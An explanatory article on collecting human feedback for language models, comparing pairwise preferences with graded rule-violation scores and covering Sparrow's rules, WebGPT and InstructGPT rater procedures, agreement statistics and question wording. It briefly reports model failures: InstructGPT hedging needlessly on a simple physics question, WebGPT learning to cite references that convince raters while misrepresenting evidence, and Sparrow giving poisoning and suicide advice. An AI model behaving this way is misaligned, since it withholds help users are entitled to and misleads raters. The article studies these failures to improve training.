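# Rule-based and question-based human feedback for language models: pairwise preferences and graded violation scores

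## What raters are asked, and the two forms their answers take

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, in a stage of training that rewards only good prediction. It therefore learns accuracy, courtesy and restraint about medical or financial advice only to the extent that the text contained them. Developers who want more than that often pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to judge the model's responses, which are the texts it writes in reply to prompts. The developers then use these judgements, known as human feedback, to change what the model writes.

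A developer must decide what to ask raters and what form their answers should take. The two most common forms are pairwise preferences and graded violation scores. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two responses is better, either overall or on a named quality. A graded violation score rates one response against one rule on an ordered scale. Developers train models on both, but the two provide different information, and a developer who collects the wrong one may not notice until the model misbehaves.

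### From judgements to a trained model

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers. The developer starts with a model that already gives passable replies, perhaps because it has trained on examples of good ones. The model then produces several responses to each prompt in a collection, which differ because sampling involves chance, and raters judge them.

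Training a language model takes far more judgements than a developer could afford to buy from raters, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and it is trained to make these numbers fit the raters' judgements as closely as possible. A reward model trained on pairwise preferences is called a preference model, and it gives higher numbers to responses that raters would prefer. One trained on violation scores is called a rule model, and it estimates whether a response breaks a given rule.

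The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from the original. Without this penalty, the model can end up repeating a single reply that happens to score well.

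Best-of-n requires extra compute every time someone uses the model, while reinforcement learning requires it only during training. A developer can combine the two, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, the dialogue model presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). Raters then judge new responses from the improved model, and the process repeats.

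### Three ways of asking

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways of collecting feedback:

- **Ranking-based:** the rater looks at several responses and picks the best, or puts them in order. Early projects gave little guidance about what "best" meant, and raters can hold quite different ideas of it.
- **Question-based:** researchers write specific questions and the rater answers them. Raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked things up on the web, answered multiple-choice questions about whether the retrieved documents were useful.
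- **Rule-based:** the rater checks a response against written rules, as Sparrow's raters did.

Questions and rules can both address criteria and constraints. Criteria are qualities that a response can have more or less of, such as accuracy. Constraints are limits that a response must not cross, however good it is otherwise. A rule states either one as a short instruction that a response can follow or break.

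Raters can give either preferences or scores, whether they are asked to apply a rule or to judge general quality. A rule can be applied to one response or used to compare two. Zhao and colleagues describe systems in which a language model replaces the rater and chooses between responses based on principles fixed in advance. To measure general quality, Bansal and colleagues told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, then collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs. The clearest demonstration is an older study that did not involve language models. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave people on a crowdwork site the same questions in two versions. For instance, some people estimated the age of a person in a photograph, while others saw two photographs and chose the older person.

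### The index fund

Sparrow's rules include "Do not offer financial advice", with an exception for general questions about investment. Suppose a user with 5,000 pounds asks whether to buy an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index. The model produces three responses.

- **Response A** tells the user to put in all of it now.
- **Response B** replies that most people in this position buy one.
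- **Response C** explains what index funds are and suggests talking to an adviser.

Response A clearly breaks the rule, and C fits the exception. B is harder to judge. A user who asks "should I buy this?" and reads that most people in the same position buy it has in effect received a recommendation, but a rater could pass the response as general information because it is worded as a statement about other people.

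Each way of asking can produce either form of answer about these responses:

| Way of asking | Judging one response | Comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or overall quality | How good is B, from 1 to 7? | Which is better, A or B? |
| Designed question | How clearly does B explain the risk of loss? | Which explains the risk of loss more clearly, A or B? |
| Rule | Does B break the rule on financial advice? | Which keeps closer to the rule, A or B? |

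In the bottom row, a careful rater doing both tasks would prefer C to B, C to A and B to A. The rater would give the violation scores on Sparrow's five-step scale: "definitely break", "probably break", "unsure", "probably follow" and "definitely follow". A would get "definitely break", B "probably break" and C "definitely follow".

The two sets of answers seem to agree when C is included, but if the developer never sampled C, the preferences don't show that B is also a violation. The preference record is then just "B is better than A", and it would look the same if raters had compared C with a slightly clumsier version of C, both harmless. The preference model learns to score B higher, and reinforcement learning then makes replies like B more likely. The violation scores, by contrast, put both A and B on the "break" side.

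Asking for an overall preference, without mentioning the rule, could produce even worse results. A rater thinking about helpfulness might well choose A, because it answers the user's yes-or-no question and C does not. Many of Sparrow's preference raters had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly picked rule-breaking responses. They suggest this as one possible reason training failed to reduce violations of certain rules, including those on medical and legal advice.

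Even when raters can declare a tie, their answer does not show whether the responses are good or bad. In the comparison task in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), "Equal" covers two responses that are equally good and two that are equally bad. An option for "neither is good" would help, but Kirk and colleagues found that most projects leave it out, which is a particular problem when raters are judging harm. Sparrow's developers partly addressed this by letting raters flag a comparison in which every response was poor. Training then pushed the scores of those responses below zero.

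Violation scores can also miss differences in usefulness. A flat "I can't answer that" follows the financial rule as fully as C does but helps nobody. A score against that one rule can't distinguish the two responses, whereas a rater comparing them would immediately choose C. Sparrow's developers collected both kinds of data.

### Ordinal and cardinal judgements

An ordinal judgement gives an order and no distances. A cardinal judgement gives a number whose size means something, so that a gap of four is twice a gap of two. Pairwise preferences are ordinal. The standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that raters choose B over A with probability

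P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Raters choose B over A about 73% of the time whether A has −3 and B has −2, or A has 6 and B has 7. Shah and colleagues note the same property in their comparison models. Adding the same number to every score would fit the data equally well, so they assume that the scores add up to zero. Because comparisons among responses reveal only differences in score, no number of them can locate the point at which a response becomes acceptable.

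The model is meant to estimate how much better one response is than another from how often raters choose it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that these estimates are wrong. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical information to dangerous misinformation, so the choice frequencies match even though the medical error matters far more. In their example, one language model fixes a medical error worth 100 units, while another makes two cosmetic improvements worth 0.2 units each and is preferred on two prompts out of three. They prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model that the developer would most prefer.

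One proposed solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This gives a cardinal measure of the gap between the two responses, which a pairwise preference lacks. But it doesn't supply a zero point, so on its own it still would not show that A and B both break the rule.

Graded violation scores are "cardinal" in the loose sense used by Shah and colleagues, who apply the word to any task in which people enter a score directly. Whitfill and Slocum are stricter. They note that on an ordinary five-point scale, a 1 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5, and by that standard violation scores are still ordinal. Unlike a preference, though, a violation score has a fixed reference point, the line between "break" and "follow".

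Zhao and colleagues describe Sparrow's score as showing to what extent a response violated the rules, but the labels on Sparrow's scale record how sure the rater is that it did. "Probably break" for response B means that the rater has some doubt, not that the violation is minor. A scale like Sparrow's is a certainty scale, whereas the steps of a severity scale record how bad the violation is.

### Measuring agreement

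A rater's score for response B is unreliable if a second rater would have scored it differently. Agreement is how closely raters' independent judgments of the same item match. Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which they give the same answer. Its well-known flaw is that when nearly every response follows the rule, two raters can match on nearly every item by ticking "follow" without reading.

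Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of matches and p_e for the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job with disagreements, dividing the observed amount D_o by the amount D_e that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Kappa and alpha both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and they can be negative. Kappa measures agreement between two raters. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, alpha can also count "definitely break" versus "probably break" as a smaller disagreement than "definitely break" versus "definitely follow".

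Now let two raters check 100 responses against the financial rule. Both mark 1 response as a break and 95 as fine, and each flags 2 that the other passes. They match on 96 out of 100, which sounds excellent. For two possible answers, *RedactionBench* (2026), a work on removing private information from documents, gives the chance term as D_e = 2 × n_0 × n_1 / (n × (n − 1)), where n counts all the ratings and n_0 and n_1 count each answer. Here there are 200 ratings, 194 of "follow" and 6 of "break", so D_e is about 0.058. The raters differ on 4 responses in 100, so D_o is 0.04, and alpha comes to 0.32. The middle row of this table holds that case, between two others with the same raw agreement:

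| Both say "break" | Only one says "break" | Both say "follow" | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 4 | 96 | 96% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Violations are usually rare. In Sparrow's data, raters found a violation of the financial rule in only 16% of 1,013 ratings, even though the ratings drew on conversations in which people were trying to provoke one.

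Published figures show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the safety of responses that included advice in regulated industries such as finance, then had them judge translations. One judge's verdicts overlapped 98.67% across six languages, but alpha was 0.09. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail at commercial recommendations. The classifications matched in 95.1% of cases, but kappa was 0.29, with over 96% of each company's failures in a single category.

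*Exposía* (2026), a work on assessing academic writing, uses a form of raw agreement, rather than alpha, as its main measure because a few stray marks on a rare fault can drag alpha below zero. This concern has some merit. In the middle row, replacing one response that both raters pass with one that both flag raises alpha from 0.32 to 0.48, while raw agreement stays at 96%. But a low alpha is still a fair warning for anyone training a rule model, which has to learn what a violation looks like from the flagged responses. In the middle row, both raters flagged only one of the five responses that either of them flagged. It is sensible to include more violations in the sample and to publish the counts alongside the statistic.

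Pairwise preferences mostly avoid this problem. If the developer shuffles which response appears first and raters cannot declare a tie, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Raters who match on 75% of pairs then have a kappa of 0.5, well above the 0.31 for the raters who matched on 96% of their violation scores.

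## Writing questions about criteria and constraints

Raters often disagree because a question leaves them to decide what it means. When asked "Is this response honest?", one rater will check whether the statements are true, while another will look for an admission of doubt. The developer has to settle the meaning in advance by turning a broad goal into questions about things a rater can see.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which nobody could inspect, so the researchers measured truthfulness instead. One measure was whether a response made up information in tasks such as summarization, where everything should come from a text the user supplied. A rater can check this by comparing the response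 with that text.

Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph that does damage in a public chatbot may help someone building a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Raters can answer these from the text, but a response could pass all of them and still do harm, so the developer has to keep checking whether more questions are needed.

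### WebGPT's comparison procedure

WebGPT's questions came mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and it answered each in a paragraph or so that cited passages from the web. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer. A flag ends the task.
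2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
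7. Weigh everything up and compare the answers on overall usefulness.

The comparisons in steps 6 and 7 used a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

Raters judged whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Suppose an answer quotes a passage to support the claim that index funds charge lower fees than most other funds. A rater who doesn't know the subject would have to research whether the claim is true, and two raters may consult different pages and reach different conclusions. They only have to read the passage to decide whether it supports the claim. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging support makes the feedback more accurate and raises agreement, because it's much easier to write an unambiguous procedure for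 checking support than for checking truth.

But training then rewards the model for finding references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also sometimes quoted poor sources. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Rating the references in step 3 partly guards against these problems, but someone must still decide which sources deserve trust, and Nakano and colleagues don't expect everyone to accept their decisions.

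For the overall rating, raters used their own judgement but roughly followed this order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information;
2. whether it answers the core question;
3. whether it adds other helpful information;
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors;
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up the list in extreme cases.

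### What training used

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall rating. They merged "much better" with "better", which discarded the strength of the preference, and gave ties a target of 50% for each answer.

They did try to use more of the rater's answers by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training target. The reward model had to predict some of those answers as well as which response wins, in the hope that this would teach it what to look for. This did not significantly improve its accuracy on comparisons held back for testing, but doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%.

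This is weaker evidence against detailed questions than it appears. For most of the project, raters had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of tasks. In the rest, only the overall rating was required, so the reward model may have had too few detailed answers to learn from. Nakano and colleagues still call the idea promising. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) takes it further. Its raters highlight the passages they like and dislike in both responses, tick reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole, and then choose between them.

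Answering detailed questions can also improve a rater's overall rating. A rater who has just marked four unsupported claims in answer A is less likely to choose it for its confident tone. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface with the same purpose, which breaks responses into claims and uses highlighting to help raters see where the responses differ. Late in the WebGPT project, Nakano and colleagues required raters to compare answers on unsupported information and coherence in every task, even though neither was a training target.

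The answers also let developers audit raters' preferences. If a rater marks A as full of unsupported claims and B as sound, then prefers A, the developer can ask why. The overall rating alone wouldn't reveal the conflict. Outsiders can't run this check on WebGPT because OpenAI released 19,578 comparisons with the questions, quotations, answers and preference scores, but not the marks on individual claims.

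### InstructGPT's questions about each response

InstructGPT's raters judged each response separately before ranking all the responses to a prompt, usually between four and nine. They gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions. Ouyang and colleagues present these as a single list, but they do different jobs:

| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Overall quality; fails to follow the correct instruction or task; makes up information; satisfies a constraint in the user's instruction |
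| Constraints | Inappropriate for a customer assistant; encourages or fails to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrates a protected class; gives harmful advice |
| Constraints only if the user did not ask for the content | Contains sexual content; contains violent content |
| Descriptions | Expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement |

The "constraint in the user's instruction" is a request such as "two paragraphs or less". It belongs with the criteria because meeting it is part of following instructions well. Sexual and violent content have their own row because, under the raters' instructions, such content was objectionable only when nobody had asked for it. A "yes" for violence in a war story the user requested therefore does not count as a violation.

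A yes/no answer suits a constraint, but for a criterion it hides differences of degree. If the question is whether a summary makes up information, a summary with one invented date and a summary that is entirely invented both get "yes".

The reward model was trained on the rankings, and the other answers were used mainly to diagnose what had changed. Those answers showed that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses to tasks based on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. An overall preference for InstructGPT could not have revealed this difference. Several other categories came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference.

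The answers also reveal only the problems that the questions cover. InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. None of the twelve questions asked about hedging, and the researchers found the problem when they used the model themselves.

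### Tests for a good question

A good question covers only one thing, but "Encourages or fails to discourage violence/abuse/terrorism/self-harm" covers several. A neutral summary of a news report about a bombing doesn't encourage terrorism, but it doesn't discourage it either, so a literal reader would answer "yes" and most others would answer "no". Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply survey research to this kind of work and recommend using language that a thirteen- or fourteen-year-old could read and putting any definitions in the question itself. People often don't open definitions behind links or pop-ups, where InstructGPT's interface kept the explanations for three of its questions.

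Raters should be able to answer a question from what is on the screen. They can't do this when asked whether a text is "potentially harmful", because the answer depends on what somebody does with the text later. WebGPT's question about support is easier to answer because the references are shown beside the answer being rated.

Raters also need to know what to do when a question does not apply. "Satisfies a constraint in the user's instruction" has no sensible yes/no answer if the user set no constraint. For a separate comparison of WebGPT with answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues wrote a short list of such cases. They told raters, for example, to read the bare title "Magnets" as "Explain: magnets" and to accept an answer that was accurate at any time in the last ten years.

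Developers sometimes leave out "don't know" for fear that raters will use it to avoid thinking. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, fewer than 3% of raters chose it, and the overall distribution of answers did not change. By contrast, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's flags for bad questions because they felt that raters were overusing them. This may be because a flag let the rater skip the rest of a ten-minute task, whereas "don't know" usually saves a few seconds, so an escape option is safer when it does not shorten the work.

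Finally, raters need to know which criterion takes priority when two conflict. InstructGPT's instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Raters could choose the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. While collecting the training data, however, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first. For the user with 5,000 pounds, the training instructions could favour response A, which says to invest all of it now, while the evaluation instructions could favour response C, which explains index funds and suggests an adviser. Anyone who reuses preference data therefore needs to know which instructions the raters followed.

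### Layout, order and wording

Even a clear question can get different answers in a different layout. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All five groups saw the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people in each group judged each tweet. Only the arrangement of the questions differed:

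| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for a whole batch of tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for a whole batch of tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

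The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, since it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them think more about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In the batch layouts, each question got fewer "yes" answers when it came second, perhaps because raters were tired.

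The effect of question order varies a lot between studies. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarize, raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and 39.3% when asked about it second. In the newer study, the gap was only 1.4 percentage points with separate screens.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on each group's labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it. For offensive language, the single-screen labels gave 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the results ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single screen in the middle. Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as a clear case for separate screens, but Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly best and suggest using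 several. Their caution seems right, since the accuracy differences are small and there is no agreed set of correct labels. Separate yes/no questions also have a weakness, because some people choose the same position all the way down a long column of identical options. That would be hard to spot in InstructGPT's list, where violations were rare.

The wording of a question can also change people's preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game. One clip might collect more points while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard the researchers intended, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. The wording of the material being rated can matter too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect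 Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts that differed only in phrasing. The average scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but with so few people and pairs, the result does little more than justify a larger study.

A developer can catch some of these problems by trying the questions on a few people and asking them what they think each one means. Asking whether the instructions are clear is not enough. All 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey said their instructions were clear, but that doesn't show that they all understood the instructions in the same way.

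A trial with people may also mislead a developer who later gives the questions to a language model. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points but raised the models' share by about 2.7 points. The layouts differed between people and models, so the exact gap means little, but the shifts in opposite directions are reason enough to test the questions on the model separately.

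### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose a developer asks raters to answer yes or no to the question "Is the response accurate and safe for this user?" for each of the index fund responses. The question covers two separate criteria. Response B, which says that most people in this position buy an index fund, could be accurate and still unsafe. Response A just tells the user to invest, so it makes hardly any factual claim to check. Whether an investment is safe for this user also depends on debts and savings that the rater can't see.

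If the model cites references, as WebGPT did, three questions work better:

- **For each response:** "Do the references back up what the response states as fact?" (All of it / some of it / none of it / it states nothing as fact)
- **For each response:** "Does the response tell the user what to do with the money? Count hints, such as saying what most people do." (Yes / no / can't tell)
- **For each pair:** "Which response is better overall? If only one tells the user what to do with the money, choose the other, even if it is less helpful."

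The question includes "It states nothing as fact" as one of its answers. If this were a separate question that decided whether the rater sees the next one, some raters might answer it to avoid more work. Eckman and colleagues note that some people learn to say "no" when a "yes" brings more questions.

If only C cites a source, and that source covers its whole explanation, the answers should be:

| Response | Backed up by references | Tells the user what to do |
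|---|---|---|
| A: invest all of it now | It states nothing as fact | Yes |
| B: most people in this position buy one | None of it | Yes |
| C: explains index funds, suggests an adviser | All of it | No |

A trial of C might still show that some raters think "talk to an adviser" tells the user what to do with the money. The developer should then add that suggesting an adviser does not count.

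## Writing rules that raters can apply

The note that suggesting an adviser does not count is an exception, and rules need exceptions as much as questions do. A rater must decide what a rule covers, whether it applies to the response, and whether the response violates it. The developer can settle much of this in the wording of the rule.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they divided these goals into 23 rules:

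| Group | Rules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Harmful generalizations about groups; microaggressions |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Threats, insults, sexual aggression, attacks on someone's identity, other hateful language |
| Posing as human | 4 | Claiming a body, a life history, or feelings and opinions; building a relationship with the user |
| Misinformation | 7 | Obvious falsehoods, assumptions about the user, claims to have acted in the real world, conspiracy theories, medical, legal and financial advice |
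| Helpfulness | 4 | Making sense, staying on topic, addressing the user's question, avoiding repetition |
| General harm | 1 | Anything that could be considered harmful |

The researchers based the helpfulness rules on faults they had seen in the original model. The model rarely wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it, so they couldn't find harm rules the same way. Instead, they read published work on the harms of language models, wrote rules against those harms, and looked for conversations in which the model broke the rules. They avoided broad words such as "toxicity", which people understand differently, and worked from a more detailed classification of abusive language online. They asked an in-house legal expert to help word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

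Each rule is short and makes sense without the others, since a rater might get a different one with every dialogue. Two examples are "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not build a relationship to the user". Exceptions follow in brackets. The legal rule begins "Do not give specific legal advice; instead suggest asking a lawyer", followed by an exception for general questions about the law. Without this exception, a rater could reasonably mark an explanation of what a contract is as a violation.

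Some harms are hard to write as rules that raters can apply. Glaese and colleagues left out doxing, the publication of someone's private details, because they weren't sure how to turn it into a rule. Their rule on microaggressions covers statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways", so each rater has to decide what counts as subtle. Raters' agreement on this rule was low.

Narrower rules seem easier to apply, but there are more of them. Glaese and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep more than a handful in mind, so they asked raters to check a dialogue against at most five.

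### One general rule or many specific ones

Writing and checking many rules is a lot of work, so Glaese and colleagues tested whether the single general rule "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful" would be enough. They collected 1,078 dialogues. In 538 of them, people tried to make the model break one specific rule, while in the other 540 they tried to make it break the general rule, with the specific ones listed in the instructions as examples. Other raters then checked all the dialogues against all the harm rules, with two raters for each rule.

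To compare the specific rules with the general rule, the researchers combined the answers on the specific rules into one answer on whether the dialogue broke any of them. Alpha was 0.53 for this combined answer (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46), and the intervals do not overlap. Clearer wording may not explain the whole gap, because breaking any one rule counts as a violation in the combined answer, and alpha tends to be higher when violations are more common.

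Specific rules also helped people find failures. People were more likely to make the model break a rule when they targeted that rule than when they targeted harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people seldom thought to try even though it was on their list.

The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 rule-specific dialogues and tested them on the rest. One classifier received a dialogue and a rule, and estimated the probability that the dialogue broke that rule. The researchers used its highest probability across all the rules as the estimate that the dialogue broke any rule. The other classifier received only the dialogue and estimated whether it was unsafe. The researchers compared the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue. Guessing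 gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Classifier that receives the rule | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that received the rule did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. That matters when collecting more data means exposing more people to abusive text. But the test set held only about 160 dialogues, and some of the gap could come from the classifiers' designs, since the first answered a yes/no question in words and the second had a simple numerical output added to the model.

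The general rule did catch harms that the specific rules missed. Glaese and colleagues searched 566 dialogues probing the general rule (slightly more than in the comparison above) for cases where raters saw harm but did not agree on any specific violation. They found 36 candidates, and one of the researchers confirmed that 19 showed a new kind of harm. Five contained advice on killing or poisoning people, and three contained advice on suicide. In another, the model pretended to read out the search history of the user's husband, and in a milder one it remarked that "some people look funny".

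Nineteen is a minimum, because the search covered only dialogues with particular patterns of ratings. The specific rules also missed advice on poisoning, which is an obvious danger. A developer should therefore keep a catch-all rule, but mainly to find out which rules are missing. Raters agree too little about general harm for it to be a good measure of how often a model misbehaves. Someone also has to read the dialogues the catch-all rule flags and decide which ones call for a new rule, since a developer may want a rule about poisoning but not one about people who look funny.

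### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A developer can find out whether a response broke a rule in two ways. Raters can report a fact, such as whether the response recommends a purchase, and the developer can use it to decide whether the response broke the rule. Or raters can read the rule and judge the response against it. If the rule depends only on that fact, both methods should give the same result.

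Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 crowdworkers judged every item under each of two conditions:

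- **Descriptive:** the workers did not see the code. They answered yes or no to whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.
- **Normative:** the workers read the code, answered whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive condition produced more violation verdicts under all four codes. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two conditions gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meal photographs and on 63% of those that workers found hard to agree on. For comments, the overall figure was 3.5%.

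Workers in the normative condition also selected individual features less often, for 11 of the 12 features, so the result is not explained only by three questions giving a worker three chances to say "yes" by mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested other explanations. Telling the descriptive group the purpose of the judgement, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict. The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when accusing someone of breaking a rule, because a wrong accusation can do harm.

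The difference carried over into training. Models trained on descriptive labels reported more violations than people who had read the code. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

Developers who follow the advice to replace broad questions with factual ones may mistakenly apply a rule more strictly than they intended. For example, a developer who counts every "yes" to "Does the response tell the user what to do with the money?" as a breach of the rule on financial advice will probably record more violations than raters who have read the rule. The developer may want this strict reading, which is reasonable if a single piece of bad financial advice could be expensive, and factual questions are a good way to get it.

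A developer can measure the gap by having raters answer factual questions about a sample of responses and also judge directly whether the same responses break the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing a model on direct judgements, even if its training data came from factual questions. The gap may be small for chatbots. The codes in their study applied to people's clothes, meals, pets and comments, and raters may be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot than a person.

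### Vague rules

Some developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Researchers have used both to study what goes wrong when a judge applies a written rule. The judges in these studies are language models, so the figures don't apply to human raters, but the faults in the wording would often cause problems for people too.

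He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five models judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

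They measure how far the judges are split with entropy, where p_y is the share of judges who give verdict y:

D = −Σ p_y log p_y

With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when five judges all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. A developer can average D for each rule over many conversations to see which rules to rewrite first.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted Anthropic's rules. Anthropic had written them for choosing between two responses, for instance the one that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The adapted version requires every response to support and encourage these things. To apply it to a single response, a judge has to know how much support is enough, which doesn't matter when comparing two responses. The judge also has to know what to do with a response such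 as a soup recipe, which has nothing to do with freedom. A principle that works for pairwise preferences may therefore be useless for violation scores until the developer adds a threshold and says when the principle applies.

Adding detail to rules usually helps. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used the rules of r/AskReddit, a large Reddit forum whose moderators have refined them for more than ten years. A language model audited about 37,000 moderation decisions three times, first with only the rules' headlines and then with two further layers of text added in turn. The full text reduced the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points, of which 9.4 came from the first added layer, a description of each rule. A developer short of time should therefore write a description for every rule before expanding any of them further.

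Exceptions often cause trouble, even in detailed rules. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), leading models applied long definitions of harmful content to real conversations. Many of their remaining disagreements arose where a rule against slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, tended to react to harmful keywords and skip the exclusions that followed. In 93% of its disagreements with the larger Claude Opus 4.6, it had flagged too much. A hurried rater could easily do the same, which is a good reason to keep exceptions short and right beside the prohibition, as Sparrow's rules do.

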